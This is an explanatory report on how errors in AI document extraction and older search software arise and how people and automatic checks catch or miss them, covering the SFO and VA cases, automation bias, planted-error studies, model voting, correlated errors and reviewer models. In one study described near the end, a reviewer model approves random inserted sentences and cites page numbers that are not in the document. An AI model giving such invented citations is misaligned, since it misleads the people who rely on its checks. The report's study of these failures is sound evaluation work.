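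During a prosecution connected with the security company G4S, defense lawyers found a punctuation problem in the Serious Fraud Office's (SFO) document searches. According to the Law Gazette, the searches had initially missed vast numbers of relevant documents. A defense lawyer in the case writes there that some of the SFO's search staff seem to have known about the problem, but either did not tell the people choosing the search terms or did not realize how much it mattered. The SFO acknowledged in a letter, quoted in a later information request to the agency, that two of its case teams had not known about the problem.

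After the G4S case collapsed, the SFO reviewed at least 66 past cases that had used the software and reported finding nothing that cast doubt on a conviction. The same defense lawyer points out that it is unclear in how many of those cases the SFO reran the searches, and without rerunning them it could not know which documents it had missed.

As the review neared its end in November 2025, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) found another fault in Autonomy, the software it had already replaced. Autonomy had not always properly unpacked files that contain other files, so some items may never have been searchable. The Law Gazette reports that this may have affected about 20 cases. The SFO also found a problem with how some words appeared in the new system. It says it has fixed this problem and disclosed it to the defendants concerned.

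### How the errors came to light

| Case | Check that missed or failed to stop the error | Who inside had noticed | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London diabetes record | Staff review of the summary | The reviewer, who then saved the wrong version | The patient and a nurse |
| AI scribes | Clinician's approval | Nobody, in the cases Healthwatch describes | Patients |
| Blood pressure claims | Internal review of 167 claims | VBA's automation office, by January 2022 | Inspectors |
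| Survivors' payments | Checklist for automated claims | An analyst, in April 2020 | Inspectors |
| VA contracts | None known before the list went to staff | VA staff, according to Lavingia | Journalists |
| SFO searches | None known | Some search staff, according to a defense lawyer | Defense lawyers |

In five of the six cases, someone inside the organization had apparently noticed at least part of the problem before outsiders exposed it, but the information led to no action or did not reach enough people. VBA closed one report and defined errors in a way that excluded those in another, and the SFO's case teams never heard about the punctuation problem. Organizations need to know what happens after staff find an error, as well as how many errors staff can find.

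Most of the people who exposed the errors could compare the entries with another source. The inspectors had the original medical records, and the patients knew their own health. Only such a comparison can reveal an omission like the third blood pressure reading. Some other errors were obvious from the data alone, including the reading from 1902, the hospital in "Health City" and the 1,100 identical contract values. Simple automatic checks would have caught all three, but nobody seems to have run them.

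### Why these cases say little about frequency

Only the two VA reviews used random samples, so only they give error rates, and these are not error rates for individual fields. The inspectors counted a blood pressure sheet as deficient if it had any significant problem, and a sheet could run to several pages of readings. If a sheet had 50 values and errors were independent, a field error rate of 1.25% would make about 47% of sheets deficient, which is the share the inspectors found. The true field error rate may have been much higher, because one sheet could contain many errors.

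Neither review included a comparable sample of claims that employees had processed without the software, so the reviews can't show whether automation made the results better or worse. They also provide little evidence about current AI models, because VBA's systems relied on fixed rules and Lavingia's program used models that were already outdated in early 2025.

The other cases are known because something drew attention to them, and some errors are much more likely to be noticed than others. The false diabetes entry led to a letter. If Annie had instead omitted diabetes from a diabetic patient's record, there would have been no letter, and the patient might have gone without eye screening for years before anyone noticed.

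Suppose a group of practices has 100 records with a false diabetes entry and 100 with a missing one. If half of the first group question their invitation and two people in the second group ask why they never received one, the practices will learn of 50 false entries and two missing ones. They would probably conclude that their AI tool invents diagnoses but rarely misses them, even though it does both equally often. The 98 patients whose missing entries remain undiscovered are also the ones who most need the error found.

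A survivor who receives too little may complain, but one who receives too much may not know it. If Lavingia's program had misread a single $35,000 contract as $53,000, journalists would probably not have heard about it.

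## Experiments on people who check AI extractions

In several of these cases the organization said that a person had checked the AI's work, or should have. Human verification means that a person compares an AI's extraction with the source document and corrects it. If the AI gets a share *e* of fields wrong, the checker catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the checker also spoils a share *f* of the right values, the residual error rate is

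*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If 5% of fields are wrong, a checker who corrects 80% of the errors and introduces no new ones leaves 1% of fields wrong. If the checker also makes 1% of the correct values wrong, the final error rate is almost 2%.

### What remains after a check

The largest test took place within six ongoing systematic reviews. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, had Claude models extract data from 63 published studies and a person verify each extraction. They compared these extractions with a standard human-only extraction of the same 9,341 items, and the people who judged the differences did not know which method had produced each answer.

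| | AI, then human check | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The checked extractions still averaged 13 incorrect items per study out of about 148, and three or four of those errors were major. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

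The difference in major errors could be due to chance. Even the two-point difference in all errors is less certain than the published margins suggest, because they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, and items from the same paper are rarely independent. The study also compares only finished extractions, so it doesn't show how many of the models' errors the checkers caught.

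The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is a protocol that describes a similar planned comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 clinical trials. Its adjudicator will look only at items where the two methods disagree, so if both make the same mistake, it will count as correct.

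A smaller study found a much larger benefit. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) gave four clinicians at Mount Sinai in New York 20 patients each. The clinicians searched the records themselves for ten patients. For the other ten, they corrected the output of MedGemma 3, an open Google model, in an interface that opened the source note and highlighted the passage behind each value. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%.

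The manual score is low, but patients in this group had a median of 279 notes, or very roughly 70,000 words, which is too much to read in nine minutes. The model probably helped most by finding the relevant notes, and the gains were largest for fields that required information from several notes.

How much the clinicians' checking added is less clear. MedGemma alone averaged 92% on the nine fields for which Neuse and colleagues could score it, but it found nothing on three others, which lowered its overall average to 69%. The user study covered a somewhat different set of fields, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 89%. The reference standard is also weak because it came from one clinician. The paper gives two different rates for how often this clinician matched two manual reviewers when they agreed on a value, 81% in one place and 100% in another.

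When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor without a trial, but somebody should first check that the paperwork supports the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who did this check with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster than people without one. The published figures imply error rates of about 6% with the assistant and about 12% without it. People with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing.

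### Planting errors to see who catches them

To measure what share of errors people catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the easiest way is to plant them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They showed 162 members of the American public 15 answers each, which an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. In one, the location of a study was Alberta instead of Scotland.

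One group checked the answers against the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that search software picked as most relevant. The third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of this table are approximate and calculated from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
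| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People who read the explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The groups' overall accuracy still did not differ significantly, because these people also accepted nearly all of the right answers, which were the majority. If the same rates held for 1,000 fields with 50 errors, people checking against the full article would miss about 13 errors, and people checking against the explanations would miss about 30.

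The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The model still argued against some of the wrong answers. The researchers also made the checkers look better by excluding responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting material. An office worker with a queue of invoices can approve a value without opening anything.

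The kind of support affected accuracy for lists and summaries but made no measurable difference for short facts such as a location. In a contract, the end date is closer to a short fact, and a description of termination rights is closer to a summary.

These participants were members of the public with no stake in the data. Experiments with professionals have mostly concerned diagnosis, where the checker has to judge a case instead of looking something up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when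 it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

### Why people miss them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The mammogram results fit it well, but they don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without a suggestion. A simulated diagnosis test with 223 health professionals included that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. The answers helped only where the model was right, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

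There are signs of the same thing in documents. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied AI summaries of hospital stays at NYU Langone in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of physicians' summaries, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's. The researchers did not plant the errors, so nobody knows how many there were or what share the junior doctors caught.

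People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have observed it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. The miss rate was lower when cancerous cells were more common. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student, because voting amplifies a mistake that most voters make.

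This makes adding a second checker less useful. If both checkers have spent the day looking at correct records, both will tend to expect the next one to be correct, so they will tend to miss the same errors.

It also means that people may check a more accurate AI less effectively. To take invented numbers, suppose a new model cuts the field error rate from 10% to 2%, but checkers who used to miss a quarter of the errors now miss half. The error rate after checking falls from 2.5% to 1%, a 2.5-fold improvement, although the model itself improved fivefold. The effect may be weaker in extraction than in cancer screening, because a wrong date is easier to recognize than a cancerous cell. When errors are common, checkers have more reason to keep looking. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by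 speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

A checker who looks up each value on a list of extractions won't find a clause that was left off the list. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues, about legal drafting, that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. In the bowel disease study, a value that the model missed never appeared on the clinician's screen. A fixed schema helps somewhat because a blank field is visible, but it won't reveal that the thirty-ninth row of a price table is missing.

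The evidence that people catch fewer omissions than wrong values is mostly indirect. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, missed items were the most common error in AI extractions that people had checked, but also in extractions that people did alone. Ten physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reported missing information in AI summaries more often than invented information, so they noticed some omissions, but it is unknown how many they overlooked.

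People can also disagree about whether an omission is an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented detail. When the study's six physicians wrote notes by hand for the six patients whose drafts had omissions, they left out the same item as the AI 58% of the time. The invented detail was a splint and dressing, and every physician except the least experienced removed the mention of it from the draft.

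Time pressure is the most obvious explanation for missed errors, but it has the least evidence. People needed 45.8 seconds per answer when they had the full article. At that rate, checking the 26 fields of one contract takes 20 minutes, and checking 10,000 contracts takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI output in such volume pushes reviewers to hurry and miss more, but does not test this experimentally. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of how staff extract data from ultrasound reports into 185 fields, reports that routines with a lot of verification cause fatigue and more silent errors, but does not measure how many more. Detection depends heavily on effort, at least for AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model caught 32% of planted wrong figures with one lookup and all of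 them with nine.

### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for links to the source passage. The interface in the bowel disease study included them, but the study did not test their effect separately from that of the model's output. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given three paragraphs were 28% faster than people given the whole article and caught at least as many errors. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough information to confirm them.

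A link can only lead to text that the software has found. In the valve contract, a link from the renewal field would open the termination clause, and the checker would have to notice that it is the wrong clause. If an amendment in another folder changed the value, the linked passage will still support the outdated one. Showing the surrounding page helps the checker notice a wrong clause, but it doesn't reveal an amendment stored elsewhere.

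Explanations from a model seem to be a poor safeguard against its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers were often no better than the first, or worse. Showing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the estimates are extremely imprecise. An explanation that gives the case for and against an extracted value might work better than one that only defends it. Irons and colleagues note that this approach has shown promise in fact-checking but has not eliminated the problem.

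A remedy that takes more work is to have the person extract the data before seeing the AI's answer. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted comparisons of methods from scientific papers, GPT-4 checked their entries against the source, and a person settled any disagreement. The researchers chose this order to avoid automation bias but did not compare it with the reverse order.

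There is still a good argument for having a person and the AI extract the information separately and then comparing their answers. If the AI misses a clause and the person finds it, the omission shows up as a disagreement. Mistakes that both make will still get through, as they do when researchers score an AI against human abstractors. Someone must also settle the disagreements without deferring to the AI. The rare blood disease experiment suggests that people may defer to it even after giving their own answer, so it is safer to use a third person who doesn't know which answer came from the AI.

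This method saves no extraction time, since a person still reads every document. An organization could reserve it for the most important fields, such as the renewal notice period, and check the rest as usual.

The last remedy is to plant errors in the work that people check and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. In the closest experiment, again on blood cells, Epping and colleagues recruited 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Users got immediate feedback on one third of the images, which had known answers. The other two thirds were the actual work, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the actual work. When half of the feedback images did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

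The change raised the overall share of cancerous images only from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may matter as much as the higher share of cancers. With an accurate extraction system, a company would have to plant many errors. If 100 of 10,000 fields are wrong, it would have to plant 1,000 more to bring the share of wrong fields up to about 10%, and then remove every one it planted. Planting fewer errors would still let the company estimate roughly what share each checker catches, which helps in estimating how many an audit has missed. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a checker who catches "Alberta" may well miss 30 days in place of 90.

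Epping and colleagues also asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. With the 20% feedback, a majority of nine yes/no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers averaged nine probabilities and adjusted them using the images with known answers, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Having nine people check each field is impractical for most contracts, but a single checker could still mark doubtful values for a colleague.

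### Months of routine checking

Irons and colleagues' participants worked for 17 minutes on average, and the clinicians at Mount Sinai handled 20 patients each. Everyone knew that researchers were studying their work. In the experiments with planted errors, about 30% of the answers were wrong, so nobody could get used to a system that is nearly always right. After several months and thousands of correct records, a checker might stop looking closely. They might also learn the system's common errors, such as copying notice periods from the wrong clause, and become much better at catching them. Short experiments can't show which effect is stronger, or what happens when experienced checkers leave.

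Records from routine use are hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured how much physicians changed 960 notes drafted by an AI scribe. They changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Edit counts alone can't show whether a physician at the low end had good drafts or had stopped reading them.

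## Tests of automatic error checks

Software can check every field of every record, but the errors it can catch depend mostly on how much information each check uses. A format rule uses only the value and the schema, while a model acting as a reviewer rereads the whole document.

### Format and range rules

*Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) gives the example of an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024. If a model returns 1530.50 as the amount and 31 February 2024 as the date, a calendar rule rejects the date, but the wrong amount could go undetected because 1530.50 is a valid amount.

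A range rule would have caught the blood pressure reading from 1902, and at least one commercial oncology database runs similar checks for implausible records. Narrow ranges catch more errors but also reject unusual values that are correct. If the manufacturer required every renewal notice period to be between 60 and 120 days, the rule would catch the incorrect 30-day period in the valve contract, but it would also reject every contract that really has a 30-day period.

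Format rules now catch very few of the errors that good models make. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) had models extract 18 fields from each of 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis, or 540 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini made no format errors with the final prompt, so a format check would have missed all of the 52 to 60 values per model that differed from the reference.

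Rules can also test the wording of a value. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to search 919,783 notes from the Department of Veterans Affairs for 11 kinds of substance use disorder. It returned 622,551 diagnoses. To pass, a diagnosis had to contain a term from one list, such as "disorder" or "withdraw", and none from another, such as "denies" or "history". These rules removed 81,368 diagnoses, or 13%.

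The researchers did not count how many of the removed diagnoses were correct. The list of forbidden terms includes "treat", so the rules would delete "severe alcohol use disorder, in treatment". Mahbub and colleagues accepted such losses because they considered a false diagnosis more harmful than a missed one.

### Sums and comparisons with other records

The items in a financial table must add up to the printed total, which provides a check on the extracted figures. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to the 2020–21 finances of the Indian state of Karnataka, which fill seven volumes and 1,054 pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each page as an image, together with the data from the page before. A program then added up the detailed items under each heading and compared the sum with the printed total. It also compared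 totals that appear in two different tables.

| Check | Times run | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Items add up to their total | 1,634 | 1,304 (80%) |
| Two tables give the same total | 677 | 648 (96%) |
| Both | 2,311 | 1,952 (84%) |

The program gave the page and row of each of the 359 failures. One total on page 3 of the first volume had figures in four columns, and only two columns added up, so a person would know to reread the numbers in the other two.

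The 84% is a pass rate and says little about how many numbers were right. A single wrong number fails a check that may cover many correct ones, which makes the extraction look worse than it is. On the other hand, there were no reference answers, so Aggarwal and colleagues could not count the errors that passed. Suppose a table lists three items and their total:

| | Correct | Two offsetting misreadings | Two values swapped | Last year's column |
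|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 400 | 430 | 250 | 380 |
| Travel | 250 | 220 | 400 | 240 |
| Repairs | 350 | 350 | 350 | 330 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |

All four columns pass the sum check. Two random misreadings rarely cancel out exactly, as they do in the second column. But swapping two values under the same total never changes the sum, and last year's figures add up to last year's total. A table in thousands that is misread as single units also passes, because the total shrinks by the same factor as the items. Wrong scales and wrong periods were the most common errors in the tests on company filings, so a sum check offers little protection against the errors that newer models still make there.

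Aggarwal and colleagues plan to have the model repeat the extraction until the checks pass. This would raise the pass rate, but some repeats could pass with errors that cancel out, and nobody would have a reason to look at them.

A program can also compare extracted values with another database, but that database may have its own errors and gaps. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 hospital notes with the same patients' tables of measurements, prescriptions and diagnoses. Of 8,042 items in the notes, 2,195 (27%) disagreed with the tables, and the share was 42% in discharge summaries. Because these conflicts are in the hospital's own records, a check against the tables would flag more than a quarter of these items even if the notes were extracted perfectly.

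Agreement between two databases can also be weak evidence of accuracy. Mahbub and colleagues compared the model's diagnoses with the official diagnosis codes for the same visits. The two matched on alcohol in 75% of visits and on inhalants in 99.9%. But only 0.07% of the patients had a code for inhalants, so a program that never reported an inhalant disorder would have scored about as well.

### Requiring the source passage

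In another check, the model must return the passage that supports each value, and software searches the document for that passage. Mahbub and colleagues used a looser version that allows for paraphrase. Their software converted each diagnosis, and every stretch of the note of the same length, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It discarded the diagnosis if no stretch was similar enough to it.

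The check removed 9,457 (1.7%) of the diagnoses that had passed the wording rules. Many of the removed diagnoses for rare substances came from nearly empty notes, such as "see admission note", for which the model had reported disorders of every kind. The check is good at catching diagnoses invented in this way.

The check cannot determine whether a passage means what the field requires. A note may mention a disorder from years ago or contain a standard form with "alcohol use disorder" printed on it. When Mahbub and colleagues later had a larger model review some of the remaining diagnoses, most of the errors were mentions like these or guesses from phrases such as "heavy drinker".

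Checks for exact quotations have the same weakness. In Nandula's test on company filings, about 9% of answers were wrong despite a genuine quotation. The valve contract's 30 days would also pass, because it would take another reader to recognize that the quoted sentence is about termination, not renewal. These checks also miss omissions, because a blank field has no passage to look up.

### A second reading

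The cheapest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers from the same model to each question. In one part of the study, the model's answers to science questions agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of the answers in those cases were wrong. These questions are much harder than finding a date in a contract, but models also repeated the same wrong answers in the earlier test on lung clinic notes.

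Poser and colleagues used three models from different companies and accepted any value that at least two of them gave. The table shows how many values differed from the reference, both in four fields of 30 values each and across all 540 values.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Pro | o3-mini | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease activity on MRI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Date of last MRI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
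| Previous immunotherapies | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Walking aid | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| All 18 fields | 58 | 60 | 52 | 36 |

The vote removed every error about disease activity on MRI, where the models evidently made mistakes on different patients. It did not help with walking aids, because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

The researchers then reviewed the 36 remaining differences and judged only eight to be real errors, or 1.5% of all values. The rest were defensible readings, such as a date that was a few days off. By the same standard, neurologists got 2% of values wrong. These figures probably understate the models' errors, because the researchers had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports. They also did not review the single models' differences in this way, so it is unclear how many real errors the vote removed.

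The vote was almost useless for flagging errors. The three models failed to reach a majority on only three of the 540 values, and a person who checked only those would have found none of the eight real errors. Having a person check every value on which the models were not unanimous would catch more errors, but Poser and colleagues do not report how many values that would be.

### How often two readers share an error

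Suppose two readers each get 4% of fields wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of fields. If half of one reader's errors recur in the other, both are wrong on 2%. For 10,000 fields, that gives:

| | Independent errors | Half recur | All recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers wrong | 16 | 200 | 400 |
| Only one reader wrong | 768 | 400 | 0 |
| Both readers right | 9,216 | 9,400 | 9,600 |

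The readers with correlated errors agree more often than the independent pair, so they look more reliable, even though they share more than twelve times as many errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers all these cases. If the readers' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of items on which both are wrong is

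*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A correlation of zero leaves only the first term. The case in which half the errors recur has a correlation of about 0.48.

The earlier study of knee surgery papers gives a rough estimate of how strongly two models' errors correlate in real extraction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to give a fully correct answer in 45 of 384 fields, and exactly one of them failed in another 24. If they had failed independently at the same rates, both would have failed in about eight fields. The implied correlation is about 0.75, although this counts incomplete answers as well as wrong ones.

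Most other measurements come from multiple-choice tests. These can show whether two models that are both wrong also give the same wrong answer, which matters because comparing their answers reveals an error only if the answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one public leaderboard and 42% on another, where random choice would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

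Adding more readers therefore helps less than it seems it should. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Deciding whether a quotation supports a value is a similar task. If *k* models have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

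*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of those sentences were ambiguous, however, and the reference was a majority vote of 100 people who often disagreed.

The correlation between models' errors varies a lot with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77. An average over pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that the average understated this risk by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science.

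Using models from different companies may only slightly reduce the number of errors that both miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an organization would do better to test the pair it plans to use than to assume that models from different companies will catch each other's errors.

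Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check for shared errors that needs no reference answers. It gives each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It would probably miss the valve contract's error, because two models that rely on the termination clause would consistently answer that the notice period is 30 days.

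### Confidence scores and signals inside the model

Many systems give each field a confidence score and send low-scoring fields to a person. One common score uses the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote the value. A low probability can reveal a smudged digit. But a model may wrongly copy the 30 from the termination clause with near certainty, because the number is legible.

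Goh and Mueller compared this kind of score with judge models and with a scoring product from Cleanlab, where they work. Cleanlab's product performed best on every dataset, but the detailed results appear only in graphs. Probabilities varied widely in usefulness between models and were unavailable for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at the time. Goh and Mueller suggest that people could review only the 1% to 5% of cases with untrustworthy output. This is hard to reconcile with Cleanlab's own benchmark, in which GPT-5 made at least one error in 70% of insurance claims.

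In an independent test from the University of Toronto, *Relational Deep Dive*, Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) used small classifiers to predict whether an extracted value was wrong. The classifiers' inputs were the numbers that an open model, Qwen3-30B, computes internally while it writes each value. The researchers trained the classifiers on 50 checked entries and used another 150 to set the threshold for an alarm. The user chooses what share of errors the system should catch, and the method guarantees that share on average, but only if new documents resemble the checked ones.

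On one set of documents, which GPT-5 had written from database tables, the model alone got 93.8% of values right. Stricter settings gave these results after review:

| Data sent for review | Values right after review | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 94.7% | 8 |
| 9.2% | 97.5% | 37 |
| 31% | 99.8% | 608 |

The figures don't quite fit together. The queries returned 1,733 rows on average, and 31% of that is 537, which is fewer than the 608 false alarms. The overall trend, that removing the last few errors causes many more false alarms, is more believable than the exact numbers. The final step cut the remaining errors from 2.5% to 0.2% but produced 16 times as many false alarms.

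On the public CUAD contracts, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 98.3%, but part of the gain came from a better way of splitting long contracts. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it doesn't work with most commercial models.

Classifiers like these may need retraining for every type of document. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to pick out false statements among those that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true statement, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64% to 66% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

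### A model as reviewer

A reviewer model checks extracted values against the document for mistakes. At Box, Han and Jalagam had a model give each value from the CUAD contracts a score between 0 and 1 and correct those it considered wrong. The share of values that matched the reference rose from 73.3% to 80.5%, and on hard cases from 61.1% to 76.6%. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one.

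The reviewer still left many errors in place. The original extraction differed from the reference on 26.7% of values, but the reviewer changed 13.7% of all values. Even if every change had corrected an error, 13% of all values would still have differed from the reference, about half the original number. Some of these differences were probably mistakes in the reference, since Han and Jalagam found labelling errors in CUAD.

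Box also uses the reviewer's scores to monitor live extractions, because privacy rules prevent it from storing customers' documents. Its dashboard showed a success rate of 82.1%, but this is only the reviewer's estimate. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

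In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check a person's extractions from ten documents on health and urban planning. They planted 39 errors, and the model found two. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed swaps of whole columns or rows. The researchers also inserted four random sentences. The model approved three of them and cited specific page numbers for two, although neither was in the document.

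The set-up was deliberately simple. The model, from 2024, had to check many fields against five documents at once. Goh and Mueller found that judge models detected errors better when they assessed one field at a time, and in the earlier *Counting the Bandages* study a reviewer caught far more planted errors when it made more lookups. Current models would surely do better than two out of 39. But the invented page numbers are a good reason for software to look up the cited passage instead of trusting the citation.

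Mahbub and colleagues compared their AI reviewer with a clinical psychologist on a sample of 100 notes. The reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, an open model larger than the one that had done the extraction. It agreed with the psychologist 87.7% of the time on diagnoses that had no matching official code. The model slightly overrated the extraction, which had an F1 score of 0.82 based on the model's answers and 0.78 based on the psychologist's.

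### Combining checks and the cost of false alarms

Two checks that each catch half of the errors can together catch anywhere from half to all of them, and 75% if they work independently. Checks that use different information are the most likely to catch different errors. In the fiscal documents, a sum check would catch a misread digit even if every model misread it the same way. A second model reading the same page would be more likely than a sum check to catch figures taken from last year's column.

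Mahbub and colleagues first ran the checks that needed the least computing, the wording rules and the source check, which reduced the number of diagnoses from 622,551 to 531,726. The reviewing model then examined only the diagnoses without a matching official code, which came from 80,006 notes. The psychologist reviewed 100 of those notes.

This order saves work but leaves two gaps. First, an old diagnosis that happens to match a code never reaches the reviewing model. Second, omissions are checked even less. With 11 substances and 919,783 notes, the model could have reported a disorder in about 10.1 million places, but it left 9.5 million blank, and neither the rules nor the source check applied to these blanks. Comparing them with the official codes can reveal some missed diagnoses, but not those that are also missing from the codes.

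Every added check also brings false alarms. If five rules each flag 2% of correct values independently, together they flag almost 10%. The burden on reviewers depends on how accurate the extraction already is. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong values and 4% of correct ones. Chao and colleagues' system wrongly flagged between 2.7% and 7.2% of correct values at its default setting. In 10,000 fields, the result would be:

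| Wrong values | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 380 | 54% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 396 | 19% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 399 | 4% |

As the extraction improves, real alarms become rare but the number of false alarms hardly changes. People in Irons and colleagues' experiment needed 45.8 seconds per check when they had the full article. At that rate, checking the 486 alarms in the middle row would take about six hours and checking all 10,000 fields would take 127 hours, so the alarms still save a lot of work.

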